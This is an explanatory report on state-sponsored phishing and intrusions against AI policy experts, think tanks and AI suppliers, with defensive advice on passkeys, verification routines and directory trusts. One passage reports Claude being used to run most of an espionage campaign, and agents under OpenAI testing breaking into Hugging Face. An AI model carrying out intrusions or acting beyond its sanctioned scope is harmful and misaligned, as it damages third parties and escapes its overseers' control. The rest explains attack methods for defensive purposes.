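# State-level attacks on AI policy researchers and AI suppliers

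## Why organisations outside the AI laboratories are targets

Organisations outside the AI laboratories hold information and access that governments want, and few of them can spend as much on security as a laboratory does. AI laboratories are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Discussions of AI espionage usually focus on them because they hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The outside organisations include the companies that sell chips to the laboratories, the companies from which laboratories often rent computing, the open-source projects that supply much of their software, and the bodies that test their models or advise governments on how to regulate them.

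Targets outside the AI laboratories fall into two kinds. Strategic research organisations are bodies such as think tanks, university centres and evaluators that study how AI is developing or how governments should govern it. Critical AI suppliers are companies or projects whose chips, equipment, software, data or computing the laboratories depend on. A state-level attacker is a hacking group that a government runs, pays or directs, or a group with comparable money, staff and patience. This definition is broad because victims can seldom tell a government's own hackers from a very good private team.

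### The argument of 2022

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* was written in 2022 by Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, then at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. It is mostly about laboratories working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Ladish and Heim argued that states would come to see such systems as strategically important and send their best hackers to get them, and that the systems would be very hard to defend. For example, the paper on GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the model, and the Linux kernel, one of many components in the computers that run such models, contains over 20 million lines of code.

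Ladish and Heim then briefly extended the argument to suppliers and AI governance researchers. They wrote that state hackers already commonly went through vendors to reach valuable targets, and that a country cut off from a technology by export bans had an incentive to steal it from the vendor. They predicted that governance researchers might become targets too, if attackers believed these researchers held strategic information about AI systems in development.

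None of the incidents that Ladish and Heim described involved an AI policy research group. The closest case involved Pegasus, phone spyware that the firm NSO Group sold to governments, which used it against human rights activists. Ladish and Heim reasoned that Pegasus would work just as well against people in AI policy.

The prediction's condition is about what the attacker believes, so an institute that publishes everything can still be a target if a foreign service thinks it has secrets. The institute will not know what the service thinks. Attempts against AI policy specialists are now on record, so that part of the prediction has come true, though the attackers' reasons look a little different from the ones Ladish and Heim had in mind.

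### Four motives

The most obvious motive is to learn what a rival government will do next. Think tank staff draft proposals, sit on advisory committees and talk to officials before a rule becomes public. SecurityBrief, a trade news site, reported that in July and August 2025 a Chinese state-aligned group known as TA415 emailed analysts of US-China economic and foreign policy, posing as the chair of the US congressional committee on strategic competition with China and as the US-China Business Council. A different group, TA419, phished AI policy experts in 2026, according to *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), a report by the email-security company Proofpoint.

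ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* quotes Mark Kelly, the Proofpoint analyst on that case, who saw the group's interest in AI policy as an extension of its older interest in defence, energy and foreign affairs. If he is right, this is ordinary political espionage with a new subject, and it does not depend on anyone in Beijing having a view about AGI. That makes the threat to policy researchers less speculative than it looked in 2022.

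Other attackers want to get into the laboratory itself and do so through someone it trusts. A software update from a regular supplier or a contractor's login will pass checks that would stop a stranger. Ladish and Heim give the example of Lapsus$, a criminal group that often went after employees' personal accounts to get past the second step of a login and into company accounts. Some of its members may have been teenagers, and a state-level attacker can use the same method with more patience.

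A third reason is to steal technology, as in the theft of chip designs from NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. Export controls (rules that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries) strengthen this motive because they close the legal way of getting the goods. Such theft predates the present controls on AI chips. Ladish and Heim cite a campaign from 2011 to 2013 in which Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 US drone companies and took designs. ITPro adds that Proofpoint regularly sees China-aligned groups target the semiconductor and rare-earth industries.

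Last, a government might want to slow a rival's AI development. Ladish and Heim quote a definition of information security that covers disruption and destruction as well as disclosure, but they argue almost entirely about theft. The best-known precedent for sabotage is the cyberattack that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, where the attackers wanted to cause delay more than to steal documents. RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation, lists that programme among well-defended bodies that suffered severe breaches, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. Some states therefore have the ability to carry out sabotage, but there is much less evidence that any has used it against AI companies than there is for the other motives.

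Research organisations mostly have to worry about politically motivated attacks, and suppliers about theft and sabotage. Attackers can also use either kind of organisation to get into a laboratory.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How much protection any of these bodies needs depends on who attacks it. The common terms for describing attackers come from the same RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies. It defines five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, each a rough quantity of people, time and money. It also lists 38 ways of advancing a theft of model weights and scores how feasible each would be for each capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The study places a defence against a given attack in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 for that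 attack.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, reprint the definitions:

| Capacity | People and time | Budget for the operation, up to | Who typically works at this level | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random | SL1 |
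| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

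Insiders are in OC3 even though they have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate, because they start with access and defending against them takes a similar investment. Staff grows tenfold at each step from OC3 to OC5, while budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, but makes the weaker claim that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority operations.

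RAND's scale grades operations, and a single country can mount operations at every grade. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which would cost roughly $1 billion if each used its full budget. There are fewer than 100 leading AI laboratories, so capacity is left over for other targets. The same country can also give one employee a few weeks and a ready-made phishing kit, and RAND puts the low-priority operations of capable groups in OC2. An institute therefore cannot work out which security level it needs just from learning that a foreign state is interested in it. Comparing its own country with that state does not help either, because the level depends on how high a priority the institute is for the state.

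RAND's 2024 study deals with protecting model weights and covers only measures that AI companies can take themselves. Weights are large (terabytes for the leading models), and a company can keep them on a few servers behind interfaces that let people use the model without copying it, so theft is comparatively easy to notice or prevent. The material worth stealing from a think tank is instead drafts, contact lists and meeting notes, which are small and stored in mailboxes and on laptops.

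The 2026 study comes closer to that situation. It deals with algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which exist in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in conversation. Twenty experts took part, and the list of attacks grew to 44. The new entries include elicitation, which is drawing information out of someone in conversation, and shoulder surfing, which is reading it off a screen. The experts treated human intelligence as the most pressing category. They also rated several attacks feasible at every capacity, down to the lone amateur of OC1. These attacks, all of which a small institute is vulnerable to, involve exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, the deception of staff, and compromised software components.

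Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were writing for AI developers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* also addresses developers' needs, with a design for buildings that house trained models at SL5, the highest level. A policy institute can use the levels to name the attacker that a defence should stop, but the SL4 benchmark is not a suitable purchasing list for an office of twenty people.

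### Why smaller organisations are more exposed now

An attack is worth mounting when the chance of success times the value of the prize exceeds the cost:

p × V > c

Laboratories have long met the condition because their V is so large. A small institute or a minor software supplier has a modest V, so whether it is worth attacking depends on the other two terms, both of which have been moving in the attacker's favour.

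When a laboratory improves its defences, attackers may have a better chance of reaching it through a partner than by attacking it directly. In an invented example, direct attacks on a laboratory used to work one time in ten, and better defences cut this to one in fifty. An outside evaluator with access to the laboratory's systems has not improved its security, so attackers still get into it one time in ten, and half of those break-ins lead on to the laboratory. The indirect route now succeeds one time in twenty, more than twice as often as the direct one. This argument is based on incentives, and testing it would take counts of attacks on laboratories and on their partners over several years. It is consistent with a finding in the 2024 study that strong security against one category of attack leaves an organisation open to the others.

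RAND points out that people often estimate the cost of an attack as if the attacker had to build everything from nothing. A state that already has the tools, servers and trained staff pays only the marginal cost of using them again, which is far lower, so it can add a think tank to its targets at little extra expense.

AI lowers the cost of these attacks further by replacing labour. In a March 2026 report, Microsoft described attackers who use language models to write phishing messages with native fluency, tailor them to a person's job, employer and recent activity, and, after a break-in, summarise stolen files and pick out what matters. Both uses help attackers who target policy institutes. Spear phishing, a deceptive message written for one person or a few, used to require somebody who knew the victim's field and could write about it convincingly, and stolen policy correspondence has to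 be read before it is useful.

It is less clear how far this has gone. Microsoft called AI a "force multiplier" and found that people still choose the objectives and the targets. It had not yet seen attackers use agents (AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision) on a large scale, which it attributed to unreliability and operational risk. Its most advanced example was Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that used agentic tools to build fake company websites, set up servers and test malicious software. Much of the report concerns North Koreans who use false identities to get hired as remote workers, largely to raise money. The report supports the claim that labour costs are falling but does not show by how much, because it gives no figures for what an attack now costs.

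Other events suggest that the caution about agents may soon be out of date. Anthropic had already disclosed in November 2025 that a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to carry out most of the steps in an espionage campaign. In July 2026, without any state involvement, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

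Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, expects the trend to continue, and warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. This would make the study's scale somewhat less reliable, because it measures attackers partly by headcount. If software does the work of several people, a team of three might mount what RAND would grade as a ten-person operation, and moving from SL2 to SL3 would become more urgent for organisations that never expected to need it. AI also helps defenders, as Microsoft stresses, but mainly those who have security staff or pay a provider that does.

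### Attribution, and what a report of an attack establishes

Attribution is the judgement of who was behind an attack. Investigators usually group incidents with similar technical features, label the group, and only then ask who the attackers work for. Companies use different labels for the same group, so TA415 is also known as APT41, Brass Typhoon and Wicked Panda.

Proofpoint noticed that TA419 hides its servers behind the same commercial network and typically registers its domains through the same company, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026). These habits help link the group's operations to one another, but they are weak evidence of who employs it, since anyone can buy the same services and the phishing tool it adapted is open source. In the press accounts, the evidence linking the group to China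 is mostly its choice of victims, who work in fields that the Chinese government cares about.

Inferring an attacker's identity from the target can mislead. Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips and a target any rival state would have wanted, but Ladish and Heim noted early hints that teenagers had done it.

Attributions also tend to become more confident as news outlets repeat them. Proofpoint's analysts wrote "China-aligned", and judged only that the activity "likely supports" Chinese intelligence objectives. Mascellino (2026) headlined the story *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, and Help Net Security's headline referred to "Chinese spies". Proofpoint had reported another phishing campaign in May 2024. *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (Axios, 2024) described those attackers as "Chinese-speaking", but two years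 later ITPro described the group as linked to China. Language is at best a clue to nationality, and many Chinese speakers do not work for the state.

Much of the public record comes from companies that sell protection, which have a reason to make threats look serious. The advice in Microsoft's report, for example, consists largely of instructions for its own products. These companies also see only what their products detect, so one that filters email will find a great deal of phishing and not much tampering with hardware. RAND's interviewees said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Vendors' reports may therefore overstate cheap, easily detected operations and miss expensive ones that are harder to detect, and there is no reason to think that the two errors cancel out.

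An organisation is targeted when someone attempts or prepares an attack on it, and compromised when the attack has a concrete effect on its systems or data. In the 2024 case, fewer than ten people, all tied to one leading US AI organisation, received an email intended to install a trojan, which is malicious software disguised as something harmless. Those facts show targeting, which would become compromise if the software ran on somebody's machine. A company that monitors incoming email sees attempts far better than it sees their results, so a long list of campaigns is good evidence of what attackers intended but poor evidence that their targets lost anything.

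### The objection that espionage moves little AI research

Even if state hackers are very hard to stop, this may not matter much. The argument is that only a small share of the research that advances AI spreads between groups by theft, and that far more spreads through published papers, open code and people who change jobs.

Parts of the 2026 RAND study could support this view. A stolen training recipe is of little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, and some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before others find them. The study also discusses DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute. It attributes this at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek had substantial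 resources, as analysts estimate that it spent well over $500 million on hardware in total, but its results can be explained without hacking.

There is also evidence that stolen techniques would be valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that jumped two years ahead in technique would need an eighth of the computing. This is an upper limit on the gain, because a thief would have to obtain all the improvements and make them work, but even a quarter of it would be worth a large operation. The low count of known thefts does not show that theft is rare, since well-hidden theft would also produce a low count. The disagreement is about how far the laboratories' unpublished work is ahead of what leaks out without theft, and outsiders have no good way to measure that.

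If the objection is right about research, attackers have less reason to break into a laboratory through a partner, but they still have some, because stolen weights would give them a working model without doing the research. The objection is weaker for the theft of hardware technology, because chipmakers guard their designs, whereas machine-learning research has been unusually open. Export controls also exist to keep finished chips from some buyers.

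Open publication of AI research does not remove the political motive for attacks or the wish to disrupt. A foreign ministry cannot learn from a machine-learning paper which chips Washington will restrict next, and a saboteur does not need to steal anything. Open publication therefore does almost nothing to reduce the incentive to attack policy institutes, which are targeted mainly for political reasons.

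## The phishing of US AI policy experts, 2025–2026

The best-documented attempt to phish AI policy specialists was by TA419, a group that impersonated other people in messages to some of them in 2026. The group had been active since at least April 2025, but Proofpoint's report of 1 October 2026 was the first public account of it, as Mascellino notes. People the group contacted before then had no published warning to compare the messages with.

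### From defence analysts to AI policy

For most of that time, TA419 tried to steal the passwords of people who had little to do with AI. They worked mainly on defence, energy and foreign policy, at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan. The group also registered web domains that resembled those of organisations including the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank in Washington), the World Economic Forum and the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association, according to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026). Help Net Security lists two of the Heritage imitations, each a letter or two different from the real name, and a domain that mimicked the official site of Shinjirō Koizumi, Japan's defence minister.

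In February 2026 the group wrote to an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee, with the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". The US military's use of Claude was publicly controversial at the time, so the request would not have seemed odd to a specialist. El Cronista's *La política de IA de EEUU, en la mira de campañas* reports that the message led towards a page for stealing logins. Even without a login, a foreign service could have learned from an analyst's honest reply what people in Washington thought about the issue.

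The July campaign began on the 8th. TA419 first posed as Lynne Parker, who had been principal deputy director of the White House's science and technology office. Later it posed as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. The emails invited recipients to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a supposed Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls and supply chains.

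These opening emails contained no malicious links. Proofpoint's researchers called them "benign conversation starter emails" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*). Only people who replied received a shortened link to what the sender described as further information. An email filter has very little to detect in a polite invitation, and someone who has just accepted one expects another message.

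Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations and declined to name them. In a story carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, Reuters identified one target as Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy. Engler had received an email, apparently from Parker, inviting him to join a new AI policy project. He told Reuters that it "felt slightly, nebulously off", and he learned from other people in the field that the sender was an impostor. Parker said Engler was one of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July.

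Engler uncovered the fraud by asking colleagues questions, but he only asked because of a vague feeling. Other recipients may not have had that feeling, and such feelings will become less useful if attackers can use language models to write in the style of any profession, as Microsoft says some already do.

### Why a relayed login defeats passwords and codes

The link in the second email passed through a domain that TA419 controlled. Behind a fake loading screen, the site checked whether the visitor was a person or an automated program, presumably to keep security scanners out. The visitor then reached a page that looked like a folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service. Clicking a document opened what seemed to be a separate Chrome window with a Microsoft login.

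The window was a fake that the group drew inside the page using an adapted open-source tool. People are often taught in security training to check the address bar before they type a password. But the address bar nearest to the password box was part of the fake, so the attackers could make it show any address.

The attackers used adversary-in-the-middle phishing, in which a fake login page relays the victim's login to the real service in real time. When the victim types a password, the fake page sends it to Microsoft. If Microsoft asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, the fake page shows the request to the victim and sends back the answer. The login also passes conditional access checks, which are the employer's rules about which logins to allow. Microsoft then issues a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a browser logged in. The attacker keeps the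 cookie and can use it to open the mailbox without logging in again.

TA419 had added its own module to the tool. The module showed the attackers each victim's progress, submitted one-time codes as soon as they became valid, and selected Microsoft's option to stay signed in, which made the stolen session last longer.

One-time codes fail here for a simple reason. An authenticator app computes the code c from a secret k, which the app shares with the service, and the current time t:

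c = f(k, t)

Neither k nor t depends on the website where the user types the code, so Microsoft can check that the code is right but not whether it came straight from the user or through somebody else. The code usually expires after about thirty seconds, which stops a thief who tries it the next day but not a page that relays it at once. A password can be relayed in the same way, and it has no such time limit.

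A passkey replaces the typed secret with a signature. When somebody sets one up, their device creates two linked keys. It gives the public one to the service and keeps the private one, k. At each login the service sends a fresh random number n, and the device signs it together with the address a of the site that the browser is really connected to:

s = Sign(k; n, a)

The service uses the public key to check that the signature covers both the number it just sent and its own address. On a fake page, the process normally stops before that, because the browser looks for passkeys that belong to the page's actual address and finds none. Even if an attacker obtained a signature made there, it would contain the wrong address and Microsoft would reject it. The drawn window makes no difference, because the browser checks the page's actual address, not what the page displays.

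Proofpoint advised organisations at risk from TA419 to adopt passkeys or another login method that works only at the website's genuine address. These methods protect users even if they do not notice the phishing, which is the main advantage over training people to spot it.

### What passkeys do not cover

If an organisation introduces passkeys but leaves the old logins on, usually so that people who lose a phone can still get into their accounts, a fake page can skip the passkey and ask for a password and a code. To the user, this looks like an ordinary technical fault. The account is only as secure as the weakest login it still accepts, including a help desk reset if staff will grant one to anyone who sounds convincing. To get the full benefit, an institute has to turn off the weaker methods and give each person a spare passkey, for instance on a small hardware key.

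Passkeys also protect only the login itself. Malicious software on a laptop can copy the session cookie after a genuine login, and an attacker who controls the laptop can read the mail as its owner does. Shorter sessions limit the damage from a stolen cookie. Keeping devices updated and restricting which programs can run on them make an infection less likely.

In other attacks, the victim logs in at the genuine site and approves a request there without understanding it. TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* describes one such campaign, found by the security company Push Security, with no known link to any state. Its fake event pages gave visitors a code and told them to enter it on Microsoft's real page for connecting a new device. Once a visitor had signed in and approved the request, Microsoft gave the attacker's session access to the account. A passkey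 would not have stopped the attack, because the visitor signed in at Microsoft's genuine address. An administrator can block this kind of sign-in for staff who do not need it, which at a policy institute is probably nearly everyone.

Passkeys are still worth adopting now, because they would have stopped the login theft that TA419 attempted in July. But they protect against only that method, and other groups that write to policy experts use different ones.

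### Attribution, and what is still unknown

According to the Reuters story, Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, which match the known priorities of Chinese intelligence. Otto notes that Proofpoint did not directly link the activity to the Chinese government.

Proofpoint inferred from the small number of targets and their specialities (AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy) that the group was interested in US policymaking and not only in stealing technology. That seems right, since an expert on export controls is unlikely to have chip designs in their email. The number of targets is less certain, because Proofpoint may not have seen every message the group sent.

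Proofpoint sells email filtering, software that detects stolen accounts, and staff training, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such attacks. However, its main recommendations, using passkeys and checking with the sender by another route, do not require its products. Engler and Parker also independently confirmed to Reuters that the impersonation took place, though neither could confirm who was behind it. Parker thought the allegation of Chinese involvement made sense, which is an informed opinion but adds no technical evidence.

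The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters. China has long denied carrying out cyberespionage. When reporters asked about a similar campaign in 2025, the embassy said that China opposes all cyberattacks and objects to "smearing others without solid evidence". People's Daily's *US allegations, reports of cyberattacks rejected* records the same position from January 2025, along with the accusation that the United States spies on China on a large scale. A government would probably issue such general denials whether or not it was responsible, so they are weak evidence either way.

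The public evidence shows that TA419 targeted experts, but not whether it got into anyone's account, which is the most important unknown. Proofpoint did not say, as Otto notes, and the victims might not know themselves, because every step of a relayed login looks normal. An institute that suspects it was a target can search its sign-in records for sessions from unfamiliar places or networks.

Similar emails have led to losses elsewhere. In March 2026 Cisco's security researchers investigated the phishing of academics, think tanks and civil society groups in Taiwan. They traced it to a campaign, which they link to China, against governments across Asia, and found about 350 infected machines in eight countries, Greig reports.

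### Three other campaigns

Two years before TA419's July emails, attackers targeting the AI field wrote to people who built the technology. Proofpoint attributes this 2024 campaign to a group it calls UNK_SweetSpecter. According to ITPro, the targets worked in universities, government and private AI companies, and included OpenAI employees. The sender claimed to have a problem with an AI tool and attached a file that would have installed a trojan. OpenAI said in October 2024 that the group had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support, and that the company's existing controls had kept the emails out of staff work accounts. Filtering was the right defence because the first email carried the malicious attachment.

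TA415's July and August 2025 campaign was closer to TA419's. Emails impersonating the US-China Business Council invited specialists to a closed-door briefing on Taiwan and US-China affairs, according to Proofpoint's *Going Underground*. Emails impersonating the committee chair, Congressman John Moolenaar, asked for comments on a draft law that would impose sanctions on China. The recipients included US government agencies, business groups, Washington law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025).

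TA415 tried to take over its targets' computers rather than steal their passwords, so passkeys would not have helped. Its emails typically linked to a locked archive on an ordinary file-sharing service. If the recipient opened the file inside, a broken PDF appeared while a hidden script set up remote access through Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's program for writing software. Programmers use this feature to work on their own computers remotely, so the connection looks legitimate, and the attackers needed no conventional malware to keep control. An office whose staff do not write software can block the feature and stop scripts in downloaded archives from running.

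The evidence about who was responsible is also much better than for TA419. Proofpoint attributed the campaign to TA415 with high confidence, based on several independent overlaps with the group's known servers, methods and targets. US indictments from 2020 identify the group as a private contractor in Chengdu, and some of the accused reportedly claimed links to China's Ministry of State Security.

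Attackers had already used a fake login against Moolenaar's committee in January 2025, when they emailed four staff members working on a confidential investigation of the Chinese state-owned crane maker ZPMC, Moolenaar told Jones (2025). The attackers posed as a ZPMC representative and used fake file-sharing notices to steal Microsoft 365 logins, according to The Hacker News' *China-Linked APT41 Hackers Target U.S. Trade Officials Amid 2025 Negotiations* (2025). TA419 used much the same trick eighteen months later, but the trick is common, so the similarity does not show that the same people were involved.

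The last case involves Russia, and the victim was not an AI specialist. Keir Giles is a British analyst of the Russian military associated with the think tank Chatham House. In May 2025, somebody claiming to be Claudie S. Weber of the US State Department invited him to an online consultation and copied in several addresses at the department's real domain. These addresses probably did not exist. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigated the case, suspected that the department's server accepts mail for non-existent addresses without sending an error. If so, Giles would have seen nothing wrong when he replied to everyone.

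After a patient exchange, the supposed official sent Giles instructions for joining a government platform, which included creating an app-specific password and sending it to her. Google generates these passwords for older mail programs that cannot handle a second login step, and anyone who has one can read the account's mail without that step. Giles followed the instructions, and the attackers got into his account before Google detected and blocked them. Google linked the operation, with low confidence, to APT29, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

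Google's Advanced Protection Program, a free setting for people at high risk, would have prevented this because it does not allow the kind of extra password Giles created. A passkey on his account would not have prevented it, because he created the password himself while properly logged in.

| Campaign | People approached | Pretext | What the attacker wanted | Would a passkey have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
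| UNK_SweetSpecter, 2024 | People tied to a leading US AI company | A technical problem with an AI tool | To install a trojan | No |
| Giles case, May–June 2025 | A British expert on Russia | A State Department consultation | An app-specific password | No, unless the account also forbids such passwords |
| TA415, July–August 2025 | Specialists in trade and US-China relations | Comments on a draft sanctions law; a closed briefing | Remote control of the computer | No |
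| TA419, February and July 2026 | AI policy experts | Feedback on Claude's military use; a committee; a Senate report | A logged-in Microsoft session | Yes, if weaker logins are off |

At least three groups ran the campaigns in the table, apparently for two countries, so the table does not show one attacker learning over time. The differences between the campaigns still affect which defences are worth having. The 2024 attackers targeted people who could get them closer to the technology, while later attackers targeted people who know what governments are planning. The 2024 pretext could have been used against any software company, but the later ones relied on the recipient's own expertise, and experts are used to strangers asking for their opinion.

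Attackers have also moved from obvious malware to software and logins that the victim's organisation already trusts. Antivirus software is less able to detect such attacks, and defence depends more on how the organisation configures its accounts and whether people check who is writing to them.

Hackers have impersonated experts before. *Chinese Cyber Actors Impersonate House Committee Chair*, a note by the law firm Paul Hastings, describes Iranian hackers who pose as journalists or scholars to get information from foreign-policy specialists, and North Korean hackers who pose as reporters seeking comment. Proofpoint expects TA419 to keep using the names of real experts.

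### How to check an unsolicited invitation

Proofpoint advised potential TA419 targets to treat unexpected messages about their own subject as a possible first stage of an attack and to verify them through "another independent medium". In practice, that means routinely checking such messages even when nothing seems wrong. For the message Engler received, the routine might look like this.

1. Decide by what the message asks for, however it reads. A request for opinions, for a file to be opened or for a login should trigger a check if it comes from an address the recipient has not dealt with before. An invitation from Parker to join an AI policy project will soon involve at least one of these.

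2. Read the part of the address after the @ sign, but do not rely on it. This would have exposed the Moolenaar emails, which came from free email accounts whose names imitated a House of Representatives address. It is much less use with Parker, because a former official no longer writes from a government account and an unfamiliar private address would be normal.

3. Look for the committee. A real one usually has a host institution, a member who will admit to being on it or a page somewhere. Finding nothing is a reason for more care, although new committees do sometimes recruit before anyone announces them.

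4. Ask the supposed sender by another route. The phone number or address must come from old correspondence, an institution's website or a mutual colleague, and never from the message itself or from anybody copied into it. One short question, "Did you write to me about an AI policy project?", would have settled the matter, since Parker had not.

5. Until she answers, send no opinions and open no links. If the invitation turns out to be real, ask for the papers in the body of an email, or go to the file-sharing service through a bookmark. A login window that appears after clicking on a link in an email is a reason to close the page.

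6. If the invitation is false, tell the person whose name it used, the organisation's IT staff and colleagues in the same field. With fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, one early warning could have reached a good share of them.

Anyone who has logged in through such a link should tell the IT staff at once so they can end every open session, reset the password, and check for mail-forwarding rules and new app-specific passwords. Changing only the password may leave a stolen session running.

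A researcher who receives three such invitations a week and spends five minutes on each would lose about thirteen hours a year to the routine, and genuine senders would sometimes have to wait a day for an answer. It would also have done little against the 2024 emails, in which the attacker posed as an ordinary customer and there was no well-known person to call. But it works even when the attacker writes from the real sender's mailbox, which a careful reading of the address would not reveal. The attacker would receive any email reply, but a phone call would still reach the person whose name is on the message.

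## A French think tank breached by two states

Nobody has said publicly whether TA419's emails gave it access to anyone's mailbox. In a French case from 2023, investigators examined the victim's systems and found intrusions going back to at least 2021. ANSSI's *Organismes de recherche et think tanks* (2024), a threat assessment by France's national cybersecurity agency, describes the victim only as a think tank working on strategic and military subjects. The attackers had taken over several directors' email accounts and the think tank's cloud environment (the files and services it kept on an outside provider's servers). This gave them strategic information and a way into other organisations.

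ANSSI linked the attack to APT28 through traces of the attackers' tools. The European Union links APT28, also known as Fancy Bear, to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In April 2025, France publicly accused the GRU of a series of APT28 attacks (Guilbert, 2025). A second group had logged in to some of the think tank's workstations and installed malicious tools, probably to spy. ANSSI does not name this group, but describes it as reputedly linked to Chinese strategic interests. The investigators also found intrusions that they could not link to any known group.

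This is better evidence than a list of phishing emails, because ANSSI could see what the attackers did after they got in, and it has no security product to sell. But ANSSI has not published how the attackers got in or the technical traces it relied on, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The link to China in particular is based on a group's reputation.

### How trust between directories spreads a breach

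The attackers reached other organisations through trust relationships between Active Directory environments. Active Directory is Microsoft software that many organisations use to manage staff accounts and computers and to control who can access what. When an employee logs in, the directory checks the password and issues a ticket, a short-lived encrypted proof of identity. The employee's computer sends this ticket to a file server, so the employee does not have to enter the password again.

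A directory normally accepts only its own accounts, which is a nuisance when two organisations work together. Suppose a university wants a think tank's researchers to be able to open files for a joint project. It can set its directory to trust the think tank's, and the two directories then share a secret key. A login works roughly like this:

1. A researcher logs in at the think tank, whose directory checks her password.
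2. She asks for a file at the university. The think tank's directory gives her a ticket encrypted with the shared key.
3. The university's directory can read the ticket, so it knows that the think tank's directory issued it. It gives her another ticket for the university's file server.
4. The file server checks whether her account has permission to open the file.

The university relies on the think tank to verify users' identities and never checks them itself. An attacker who takes over the researcher's account can therefore open anything at the university that she can. An attacker who controls the think tank's whole directory can do the same with every account in it.

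The permission check in step 4 limits the damage, but often less than people expect. Administrators tend to give some access to every logged-in user, and on many networks that includes users from trusted partners. An intruder can usually look up the partner's accounts and computers, which helps in planning what to do next.

Each trust also exposes the university to another organisation's mistakes. If it trusts k partners, and each has a chance p of losing control of its directory in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

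1 − (1 − p)^k

If each of five partners has a 5% chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is about 23%. These numbers are invented, and real breaches are not independent, but the university could secure its own network very well and still face most of this risk.

ANSSI does not say how many organisations the attackers reached from the think tank or what they took there. Using one victim to reach others is not unusual. According to ANSSI's *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026), an attacker broke into a service provider in 2025 and used its connections and stolen logins to get into several clients' networks.

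An administrator can limit a trust to named people and servers, make it run in one direction only, and end it when the project ends. For a small joint project, it is often simpler to skip the trust and give each outside researcher a guest account with its own login check. Guest accounts are less convenient, but an attacker who takes over the think tank's directory does not get them too.

### The gap between think tanks and their clients

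To explain why two foreign services targeted the think tank, ANSSI points to its work for public bodies. Attackers may try to steal such work from the think tank because its security is weaker than that of the bodies that commissioned it, and a copy is just as useful to them.

ANSSI offers this as a comment on the case and does not say that the attackers took any commissioned documents. Its other reason is that foreign states are interested in researchers' expertise itself. Most institutes probably face both problems, and keeping fewer of their clients' papers addresses only the first, because they cannot do without their staff's thinking.

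An AI policy institute that advises a government would also have a lot to lose from a similar breach, even if it eventually publishes all its conclusions.

| What an intruder would find | What a foreign government could learn from it |
|---|---|
| A ministry's request for advice, with its list of questions | What officials are thinking of regulating, and what they do not yet understand |
| Drafts on chip export controls, with officials' comments in the margin | Which options are still open, who is against them and why |
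| Notes of private conversations with AI companies | What the companies would accept, and what they fear |
| Calendars and travel bookings | Who meets whom, and where someone could approach a researcher in person |
| Everyday email | How people write and whom they trust, which helps in writing the next phishing message |

Very little of this is in a finished report, and timing also matters. If the institute recommends in June that the government restrict a certain chip, a buyer who read the draft in March has had three months to stock up.

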